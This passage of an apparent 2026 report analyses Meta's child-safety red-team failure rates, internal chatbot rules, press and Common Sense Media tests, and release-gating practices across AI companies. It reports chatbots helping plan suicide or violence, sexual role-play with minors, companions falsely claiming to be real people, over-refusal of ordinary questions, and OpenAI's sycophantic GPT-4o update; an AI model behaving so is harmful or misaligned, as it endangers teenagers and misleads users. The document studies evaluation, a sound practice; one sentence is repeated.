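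OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an even higher failure rate than Meta's, for a model the public was already using. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model failed about 73 percent of a difficult new test on conversations with people who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. But it still treated the result as a fault to fix, and a version released in October failed about 7 percent of the same test.

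The same caution applies to tests designed for teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of answers to users under 18 in six categories, with the company's protections for teenagers switched on. OpenAI again warned against reading the results as estimates of how often failures occur in typical use, because it had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

Hard prompts aren't a reliable guide to whether a new model will do better or worse than the last one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts for several OpenAI models with what happened after release. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of misbehavior had changed by at least half. Hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as well as a coin toss, while replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted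 it in 12. But for one unusual kind of misbehavior, the replay forecast was 21 times too low.

Meta could in principle have made a similar estimate, because people were already talking to Meta AI and its AI characters in June 2025, but it is not known to have published one. Outsiders could not easily make one, because AI companies usually cannot share users' private conversations, as OpenAI researchers pointed out in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Meta is correct that the test results don't show what users experience, but only Meta has good evidence of that.

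### From a test rate to a number of conversations

To get from the failure rate to the number of users affected, we need to know how often people make requests like the testers'. The calculation is:

bad conversations = all conversations × share with a comparable request × failure rate

Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot that fails 66.8 percent of the time in the child sexual exploitation category. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a request like those in the test, the chatbot fails in about 334 of 500 such conversations. If one in 50 does, it fails in about 13,360 of 20,000, so the harm is 40 times as common even though the failure rate is the same.

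Both shares are invented. Meta has never published the real share, which would probably differ between teenagers and adults, and between a general assistant and a chatbot that plays a romantic character.

The calculation also assumes that real requests are as hard for the chatbot to handle as the test prompts. Many would be easier, since most people asking about a sensitive subject aren't trying to defeat the safeguards, and this would make the true numbers lower. But innocent-looking requests can also be harder. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) describes tests of six models on requests from teenage users. Every model's rate of unsuitable answers was higher when the request lacked recognizable signs of danger, by between 14.7 and 80.0 percentage points. A red team that wrote mostly blatant prompts could miss failures that ordinary teenagers would run into.

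The second assumption is that all the other conversations go well. This matters a lot when comparable requests are rare. In the first example, 999,500 conversations contain no such request. If one in 1,000 of those went wrong for some other reason, that would add about 1,000 bad conversations, three times the 334 predicted from the test rate.

### How other companies' chatbots did

Judging whether 66.8 percent was unusually bad for a chatbot requires comparing it with other chatbots' failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The tests must be designed to measure comparable things, and each must measure its intended target accurately. They liken ignoring the first condition to judging two medical treatments by the three-year survival rate for one and the two-year survival rate for the other.

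The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million, and that a company may find more failures because it has become better at looking for them. Technology companies have an interest in a lenient reading of their failures, but the argument is sound. The Coalition also says readers should treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support. That limit applies to any conclusion drawn from Meta's three percentages, including conclusions that favor Meta.

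*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent baseline. The researchers wrote 500 prompts in twelve risk areas, including grooming, sextortion and emotional dependence on a chatbot, and gave them to seven models from five companies. Some prompts imitate a child in difficulty, and others imitate someone who wants help harming a child. Three AI graders scored every answer from 1 to 5, and an answer failed if its weighted average was 1.7 or higher. The researchers ran the whole test three times.

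Failure rates ranged from 2.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Three other models failed more than 30 percent of the time. In the category on online grooming and child exploitation, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 failed 47 percent of the time. Customers could already use all of these models, so a high failure rate on a child-safety test was not unique to Meta. But Claude Fable 5's result shows that a much lower rate was possible by the middle of 2026, a year after Meta's tests.

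Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did not test a Meta model. They looked at single replies instead of conversations, and excluded requests for sexual abuse material, which Meta's testers may have included in some form. They also set a low threshold for failure, because they wanted to measure how often a model engages with a risky request, not how bad its answer is. The graders agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other, which was only moderately. Two parents who rated the same answers gave the same verdict 78 percent of the time.

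GPT-5.4's failure rate depends heavily on the test. The model failed most of one child-safety test, but only 3.4 percent of the time on OpenAI's own difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors. Both results can be right because the tests cover different subjects, but a reporter who saw only one could wrongly assume it applied to child safety in general.

One comparison did include a Meta product, Meta AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, worked with CNN to test whether ten popular chatbots would help a user plan violence. They found that eight regularly did. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. They collected more than 700 responses. Meta AI and Perplexity helped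 in nearly every interaction, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time.

This test is stronger evidence about Meta's public chatbots than the June 2025 report, because Meta AI was certainly available and the accounts gave a teenager's age. All the chatbots also faced the same scenarios, so the ranking is more informative than a comparison between separate tests. But the test covers only violence and doesn't show how Meta AI would have done on child sexual exploitation. Common Sense Media's earlier test of Meta AI was also of a product teenagers could use.

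Meta's report gave a failure rate of 54.8 percent for suicide and self-harm. Slides on the site Better Internet for Kids (2026) report that 53 percent of GPT-5's responses to prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse contained harmful content, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4. The subjects only partly overlap and the testers worked separately, so the similarity between Meta's rate and GPT-5's may be a coincidence and does not establish that the two were about equally safe.

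### Why a high rate can still matter

Rare failures can be grave, which is why airlines and hospitals investigate single accidents. At the rate in the first example above, 334 bad conversations in a million, a service with 100 million conversations would have 33,400 bad ones. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts in even a few of those, the low overall rate would not reassure parents.

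Teenagers also do some of what red teams do, such as testing limits, daring each other and rephrasing a question when the first answer disappoints them. If a chatbot failed 66.8 percent of single attempts, and each new attempt independently had the same chance of failure, a teenager who tried three times would have about a 96 percent chance of getting at least one violating response. Judge Biedscheid later found misuse of Meta's chatbots foreseeable.

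Others may raise these subjects because they need help. Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids’ Response to Online Harm* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which 67 percent had used a chatbot or AI companion. Those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as those who had been bullied online. Their messages would look nothing like a red team's but would be about the same subject, and a chatbot with poor judgment on that subject could do them serious harm.

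Meta's phrase "what users experience" also leaves out some of the people at risk. Eight of the twelve risk areas in CAREBench concern someone who uses a chatbot to harm a child. That user may be satisfied with the answer, and the child harmed may never have opened the app. Such a user would also be persistent, so a red team's attempts may resemble his fairly closely.

For these reasons, Meta's answer works better as a correction to a headline than as a defense of a chatbot's safety. A product that fails in two out of three attempts seems to have weak defenses, even if people rarely test them. But if Meta's testers did what OpenAI did and built the test from prompts that had already defeated its chatbots, that selection would partly explain a high failure rate. If they wrote new prompts from the content policy, the rate would be much harder to excuse.

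## What chatbots had Meta already released to teenagers?

Stone's statement covers one product, but teenagers could already use Meta AI and at least some AI characters on 6 June 2025, the date of the red-teaming report.

Meta's internal documents show what its staff proposed and what its rules allowed, while outside tests show how the chatbots answered particular people. The state's account of Meta's motives is an allegation in a lawsuit, and it goes beyond what the documents show.

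### Staff warnings in early 2024

Meta released its AI companions, chatbots built for friendship or romance, in early 2024, according to a Reuters story that DZRH News republished. That date is hard to match with Meta's own announcements, because the first characters came out in September 2023 and the public could not make new ones until July 2024. Meta's safety staff were arguing about companions in the first months of 2024, and the state's lawyers obtained some of their emails and messages in discovery. The documents became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial.

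Some staff objected to Meta building chatbots for romantic and sexual interactions. They worried that adults might carry on romances with chatbots that played someone under 18, and that teenagers might do so with any chatbot.

The bluntest warnings were about offering such a product to adults. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating and marketing one for them was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

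Nick Clegg, who ran global policy at Meta until early 2025, wrote in an email that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use for the companions. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a "societal backlash".

Two records from February 2024 describe Zuckerberg's view. In one message, an employee said Zuckerberg wanted to block companions from having sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. He agreed with Sinha and Davis that adults should not be able to have romances with chatbots playing minors.

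According to the other record, a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. The published extracts don't include the staff's proposal, so it is unclear whether "less restrictive" also referred to teenagers.

These records are consistent with each other, because Zuckerberg could oppose explicit conversations with young teenagers and still accept romantic ones, or accept looser limits for 17-year-olds than for 13-year-olds. In March 2024, two employees wrote that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow people under 18 to use.

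One of the same two employees also told the other that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". This is the most damaging message for Zuckerberg personally, but the employee was repeating what managers had said about his decision, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. Reuters noted that none of the documents cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg himself. But the employees were writing two years before the trial and had no obvious reason to invent the story.

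A decision like this could affect many teenagers, even in one small state. Instagram had 195,453 users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico that month, according to internal Meta data cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. The number of them who ever talked to a chatbot is unknown.

### Meta's reply to the documents

Based on the messages, the state's lawyers alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to set reasonable limits to protect children from sexually exploitative conversations with its chatbots.

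Stone replied that the attorney general was "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to "younger users" and that adults not be able to create under-18 chatbots for romance.

The February message supports Stone on both points. It also weakens the state's allegation, because Zuckerberg accepted at least some limits. But "younger users" may not include every minor, and Stone's reply does not cover non-explicit romantic conversations between teenagers and chatbots, which Meta's written rules later allowed.

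The complaint about cherry-picking is plausible, since lawyers file the documents that help their case. Meta was in the best position to correct any misleading impression, for example by publishing the staff proposal that Zuckerberg reportedly found too restrictive, but it does not appear to have done so. Earlier, when Reuters reported on the chatbot rules in August 2025, Meta had no comment on his directives, according to Common Dreams.

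In a separate response about parental controls, a Meta representative said that parents could already check whether their teenagers were using AI chats on Instagram, and that Meta had announced further tools in October 2025, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Staff had reportedly asked for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, not just to see whether their teenagers used them. The representative did not say whether Zuckerberg had refused.

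Together, the documents are good evidence that Meta's safety staff foresaw the problem and that some of their proposals failed. The documents can't show how the chatbots behaved with teenagers, and the first public evidence of that came a year later.

### The 2025 press investigations

In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors and that some portrayed minors sexually. The findings came from outside testing of chatbots that Meta had already launched and people were using.

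The second finding is especially awkward for Meta because Sinha and Davis had warned against chatbots that sexualized minors, and Zuckerberg had reportedly agreed that adults should not be able to have romances with underage characters. Fourteen months later, sexualized underage characters were available anyway. Either Meta never built a working safeguard to enforce this limit, or the safeguard failed.

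The newspaper also reported that Zuckerberg had wanted looser restrictions on the chatbots. Engadget reported that a Meta spokesperson denied the company had overlooked protections for children and teenagers. Instagram then blocked minors from the AI Studio page, but teenagers kept access to a limited group of characters.

In August Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Under these rules, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The rules also allowed chatbots to argue for some racist ideas.

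The guidelines, a different kind of evidence from the April tests, show that some of what parents objected to was within Meta's rules. They don't show that any particular child had such a conversation, or how often it happened. If a chatbot flirted with a 14-year-old, engineers looking only for violations of the guidelines might have found nothing to fix.

Meta told Reuters that the guidelines had allowed such conversations by mistake and that it was changing its policies. A representative told Engadget that the passages allowing them were hypothetical examples, not actual policy, and that Meta had removed them. According to Communicate, Meta also acknowledged that it had let its chatbots discuss romance, self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers.

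Calling the passages hypothetical is a weak defense. Rulebooks use examples, nearly all of them hypothetical, to show what the rules allow. If the railway company's manual included a promise of a refund as an example of an acceptable answer, its staff would reasonably conclude that the chatbot could promise refunds. The claim that the passages were an error is more plausible, because large companies approve long documents that few people read closely. To judge that claim, the public would need to know who approved the passages and whether anyone objected.

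In a letter dated 8 September 2025, Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Zuckerberg how Meta had produced and approved the document, and how it used the document in developing chatbots (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He also asked whether Meta used the document "at any point during the red teaming process" and whether its red teamers had access to it. The answers would help in interpreting the June 2025 report, because its failure rates depend on the rules the testers graded by.

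After the criticism, Meta promised to change its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp so that they would avoid sexual role-play with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media published *Meta AI*, the most detailed public test of the Meta chatbots teenagers could use, on 28 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters report. Testers used accounts with teenagers' ages and wrote as teenagers might, including teenagers in distress. They followed the organization's standard plan for testing sensitive subjects on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. They tested both the assistant and companions, which included personas made by Meta, such as "Big sis Billie", and others made by users.

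Testers told the chatbot outright that they were harming themselves and got no safety message or crisis resources. In other conversations it helped plan a joint suicide, illegal drug use or the bullying of classmates. It also gave extreme dieting advice to accounts showing clear signs of an eating disorder.

Meta AI's memory made some of these problems worse. The assistant keeps notes about each user to personalize later chats. One tester had mentioned loving her sister and liking history class, but the assistant left these out of its notes and recorded her falling weight and her wish to lose more. It brought up her weight in later conversations. A red team that tests each prompt on a fresh account would miss this kind of failure.

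Some of the companions claimed to be real people, and one told a tester it had seen her "in the hallway". Common Sense Media worried that a teenager who believed such claims would be more likely to trust bad advice or share private information.

The testers found clear improvement only on sexual content, where the filters for teenagers' accounts were much better than before Meta's fixes. Some explicit role-play still got through, and the chatbot failed to recognize a description of a teacher grooming a student, apparently because the description contained none of the explicit words that usually trigger filters. These results are the closest outside evidence on the category in which the product in the June 2025 report did worst. They suggest that by August Meta had made real progress on obvious cases, but less on cases that required understanding the situation.

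Meta AI could also be too cautious, refusing some ordinary questions about friendships and growing up while answering dangerous ones. The testers credited it with giving supportive answers about sexual orientation and gender identity, and with sometimes offering crisis resources.

Common Sense Media wrote that the safety systems "regularly fail" but did not say how many attempts its testers made or what share went wrong, which is an important weakness of the assessment. The examples are responses that testers managed to draw out of the chatbot, so Meta's objection to red-teaming figures applies here too. Common Sense Media was also campaigning against the companions. It launched a petition along with the assessment, and its language is often sweeping.

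A few well-documented examples are enough to show that a failure can happen. These failures happened in Meta AI, a released product, on accounts that gave a teenager's age, so Meta could not answer that it had never launched the chatbot. Common Sense Media rated Meta AI unacceptably risky in both "assistant" and "companion" mode, so its assessment does not support treating the assistant as the safe alternative to the characters.

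*The Washington Post* also reported that Meta's chatbots had given teenagers information about suicide and self-harm. In one of its examples, a chatbot discussed a joint suicide and later returned to the subject. This example closely resembles Common Sense Media's finding, and both may come from the same tests, so they may not be independent.

### The pause in January 2026

In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls like those its staff had reportedly wanted in March 2024. Mosseri and Wang wrote that parents would be able to turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics came up. Meta planned to introduce the controls first on Instagram, in early 2026. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, so the plan did not include a full "GenAI off" switch.

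Meta also said that it had begun to model its chatbots' answers to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and up. It aimed to avoid responses that would feel out of place in such a film. The comparison is familiar to parents, but films don't respond to the viewer as chatbots do. Meta later reached an agreement with the film industry's association, the MPA, and added a notice that the MPA does not rate or endorse Meta's content settings.

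Meta had not released the controls over characters by 23 January 2026, when it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters. Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that Meta disclosed the change "quietly", in an update to an old blog post.

Spokesperson Sophie Vogel said the reason was that Meta was developing new characters for both adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, a reprint of a story from The Verge. This is a sensible reason to delay the controls, but it doesn't explain why teenagers had to lose the characters in the meantime, since Meta could have left the old ones running for them, as it did for adults. Meta must have preferred giving teenagers no characters to giving them characters without the new controls,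 although it had done the latter for well over a year.

The trial probably influenced the timing. Meta made its announcement on a Friday, the internal messages became public the following Monday, and jury proceedings began a week later. Meta knew the trial date and had handed over the messages itself. But the company had also been under pressure from journalists, senators and parents since the previous spring, and it did not mention the case in its announcement.

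When Meta announced the pause, it said that teenagers would lose access to the characters "starting in the coming weeks", so some may still have been using them when McCoy testified on 16 February. The timing may be one reason people found it hard to tell which of Meta's chatbots teenagers could use.

### What Meta has offered teenagers since

Since the pause, Meta AI has been the main chatbot Meta offers to teenagers. Most of the changes in 2026 have given parents more information about how their children use it or more control over that use.

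| Date in 2026 | Change | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| April | A list of topics the teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days | Supervising parents, first in five countries |
| July | An alert if a chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm | Parents using Instagram supervision, first in four countries |
| July | A stricter "Limited Content" setting for Meta AI | Teenagers whose parents choose it |
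| October | The topic list and the stricter setting in the separate Meta AI app | Supervising parents worldwide |

The topic list is deliberately vague. Parents might see "Health and Wellbeing" and, within it, "mental health", according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). The list has at most ten topics at a time, and the teenager can see it too, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Parents can't read the messages or the replies, which protects some of the teenager's privacy but also prevents parents from checking whether the chatbot gave good advice.

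The alerts are more direct. An AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves, and a person reviews each one before Meta contacts the parent. Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's intention is unclear, according to its announcement *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*. In the same announcement, Meta said that more than 75 clinicians had reviewed answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and that it was using their comments to improve Meta AI. Meta does not appear to have published how many of those answers the clinicians found inappropriate. That number would have allowed a rough comparison with the 54.8 percent failure rate in the June 2025 report.

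By late October the alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026). That month Meta also brought parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reported that parents could now see chat topics from that app too, while the April version had covered only chats inside Meta's other apps. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the new tools as global. Common Sense Media had tested the same app with teenagers' accounts more than a year earlier.

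All of these tools work only if a parent has turned on supervision. Meta reported in April that the number of supervised American teenagers had more than doubled in a year, but it gave no total, so the share of teenagers with a supervising parent could still be small. Teenagers without supervision rely on Meta AI's default behavior. Meta said that by July it had trained the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers. Three weeks later, Biedscheid ordered the company to prevent such conversations between its chatbots and minors in New Mexico.

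Meta also reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories in August. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the main terms as daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks at night, muted notifications during school hours and new controls for parents. None is specifically about chatbots, though teenagers who spend less time on Instagram may also spend less time with its assistant.

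It is easier to establish which controls parents have than whether Meta AI now answers teenagers more safely. Meta AI did badly in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test on planning violence. That test came after Meta began using film ratings as a guide but before all the changes in the table, so it can't show whether Meta AI has improved since.

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have released the new characters to teenagers. It has kept characters from them for most of a year, a stronger precaution than any it is known to have taken during the June 2025 tests. It has never withdrawn Meta AI from teenagers, although Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

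## Does a blocked release show that safeguards work?

If Stone was right that Meta never released the product in the June 2025 report, and that the test results were the reason, then Meta's safeguards worked at least once. Whether they work in general depends on Meta's decisions about releasing all its other chatbots.

### The case that the system worked

The testers found the fault before any teenager could encounter it, which is the purpose of testing before release. The high failure rates also suggest that the testers were trying hard. If a company's red team never found anything serious, poor testing would be a more likely explanation than perfect chatbots.

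Meta also stopped the launch after paying engineers to build the chatbot, and while its competitors were releasing theirs. Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to the NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Stopping a launch under that pressure costs money, so it is better evidence of good intentions than a statement about valuing safety.

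A blocked chatbot release is comparable to a failed drug trial. Most drugs that enter human trials are never sold, and people don't usually think a manufacturer is reckless because its drug failed a trial, though they would worry much more about one that ran no trials.

The argument would be stronger if Stone had said when Meta made the decision. If Meta dropped the chatbot within days of 6 June 2025, the test results alone were probably enough to stop the release. If it waited until September, it made the decision after Reuters had published the chatbot rules and a senator had written to Zuckerberg. The tests could still have been the reason, but managers may take a bad result more seriously when another scandal would be so damaging. A block at that point would be weaker evidence of what Meta does without outside scrutiny.

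### The case for deeper problems

A failure rate of 66.8 percent is high enough that the people building the chatbot could have found the problem in an afternoon with a handful of the testers' prompts. Either nobody checked, or somebody did and development continued anyway. Meta's safety staff had been warning about sexualized chatbots since early 2024.

How bad this looks depends on the chatbot's stage of development, which isn't public. Terrible results are normal for an early prototype without its filters. But if Meta already had a launch date, the red team may have been the last check before release. Air-safety investigators examine a near miss between two planes to find out how they got so close, even though nobody was hurt. If a company repeatedly relies on its last check, that check will eventually fail.

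The blocked release is also little evidence that Meta's other products were safe. Meta AI, which teenagers were using, did badly in Common Sense Media's tests that same summer, so whatever stopped this chatbot had not fixed Meta AI's problems.

The public learned of the June 2025 tests eight months later, and only because the state's lawyers had obtained the report. Meta's silence isn't suspicious in itself, but it means outsiders can't count how many products Meta blocked, or how many it released after equally bad results. A company under criticism has a strong incentive to mention only the products it blocked.

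Both cases can be right, because Meta may have made a good decision about one chatbot and still have an unreliable way of making such decisions. Comparing what a reliable release gate would need with what Meta is known to have helps to judge whether its process is reliable.

### A pass mark set in advance

The people running a release test should agree on the pass mark before they see the results. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch can look at a failure rate of 15 percent and decide it is fine.

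Meta has something like this for a few extreme dangers. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Meta assigns each of its most advanced models a risk level before adding safeguards. If the risk is too high, Meta commits to releasing the model only after adding safeguards and checking that they are adequate. The levels depend on expert judgment, and Meta doesn't apply a fixed set of tests to every model, but it did write down the standard beforehand.

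Child safety is not one of the three areas. EPIC complained in September 2025 that Meta's policy on high-risk AI did not mention harms to children or to users' mental health, and the updated version still concentrates on catastrophes. Meta does test for child-safety violations. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes trying thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses, tracking how often they succeed and working to drive that number "as low as possible". That aim doesn't set a pass mark, and the lowest rate engineers can reach by a launch date might be 2 percent or 40 percent.

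A high failure rate in red-teaming evidently does not automatically stop a release at Meta. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the model that now runs Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a test in which another AI system kept adapting its requests over several turns. It got Muse Spark to break the content policy 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered forbidden requests in general, so the figure isn't comparable with the failure rates in the June 2025 report. Meta may have been sensible to release Muse Spark and not the earlier chatbot, since failures involving child exploitation are especially grave, but nobody outside the company can see what standard it used.

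The value of a passing result also depends on the policy behind the test. According to EPIC, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

### Every product and every major update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the formal tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, so managers had to weigh a vague worry against good test results, and they decided to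 launch. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone.

OpenAI said this was "the wrong call" and promised that behavior problems could block future launches, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also concluded that no launch is "small". This matters for chatbots that talk to teenagers, because a company can greatly change their behavior without releasing anything that looks like a new product.

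On paper, Meta's safeguards apply broadly. Its framework describes a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company repeated its catastrophic-risk checks in July for a major update of its model. The framework also has a rule for trials with a small percentage of users, and Meta calls these trials, and even use inside the company, "deployment". If Meta's staff used the word that way in 2025, that would be another reason to think that McCoy and Stone could both have been right.

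If a new chatbot fails a hard test, the company should also run that test on the chatbots people already use, since they may share the fault. Meta is not known to have done this after June 2025. If it did, and the older chatbots passed, publishing the result would have been a strong answer to the testimony.

### Who can stop a launch

Someone who does not depend on the launch has to be able to block it. Reports from 2025 suggest that Meta was moving away from that arrangement.

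In February of that year, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* described an internal post about changes that would give privacy teams less authority to delay launches and product teams the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable. On 31 May, six days before the date on the red-teaming report, Allyn and Bond reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Previously, reviewers had to approve an update before it could go to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. A person reviews the project if it involves new risks or the team requests a review. Meta was also considering automating reviews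 of AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta objected to this account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," said Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. But he confirmed that the new process includes the questionnaire and instant decisions, and he named youth protection among the first areas to use it. Meta also told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results.

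The two sides largely agree about how the system works but disagree about how much it misses. A written rule can make sure nobody forgets a known precaution, and software may well apply it more reliably than a tired reviewer. But both can miss a risk that nobody thought to put in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He also pointed out that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not rewarded for acting like them.

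The volume of reviews gives Meta a fair argument for some automation. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, put the number of risk and compliance reviews at tens of thousands a year. Even 20,000 would mean 80 every working day. Protti added that in most cases AI now does a first pass and experts check it, and that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Meta also has fewer people to do manual reviews. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, and most of those employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025).

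A new public chatbot would presumably count as novel and complex, so under either system, people should have reviewed the product in the June 2025 report. Changes to existing chatbots are a bigger worry, because a team can honestly describe a looser filter or a new persona as routine. OpenAI, for example, expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

 OpenAI had expected its GPT-4o update to be a fairly subtle one.

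Meta says that for its most advanced models, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. But the chief AI officer supervises the director, so the director could not easily block a release that the chief AI officer wanted.

### Retesting, and records that outsiders can check

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is the best-documented recent delay. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the definition it had already published, one way for a model to qualify as critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security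 requirements.

By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did cross the threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then tested them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged this resistance and its other protections sufficient to release the model, with the most advanced hacking functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

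Outsiders could follow the threshold, the result, the delay, the repairs and the new tests, but they still had to trust OpenAI, which wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that the remaining failures were tolerable. Companies can also change their own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outpaced its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

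A safety check is stronger when someone outside the company runs it. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 while American officials reviewed the security risks, and launched them after the White House cleared them. Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, but those audits cover users' data rather than what a chatbot tells a child.

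Meta has shown with Muse Spark that it can repair a model and publish the results. It found that the model probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, added safeguards, checked them and released a long report. Outside testers also found a few ways around the model's content rules, and Meta blocked most of them in Meta AI before launch. The public doesn't know whether Meta tried to repair the chatbot in the June 2025 report, whether anyone tested it again, or whether a later product used the same model.

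### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

Meta was also testing other companies' chatbots, through a project known internally as Cannes that WIRED revealed in June 2026. Hundreds of contractors opened accounts with ages under 18 on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026. One spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts included hundreds about suicide and self-harm and at least 239 about sex or romance, according to *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026). In one of the prompts, the contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills.

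Meta called such testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice". But Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, considered a months-long project with fake children's accounts to be outside the usual standard, according to *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026). Meta had not told the other companies about the tests, which Character.AI said broke its terms of service.

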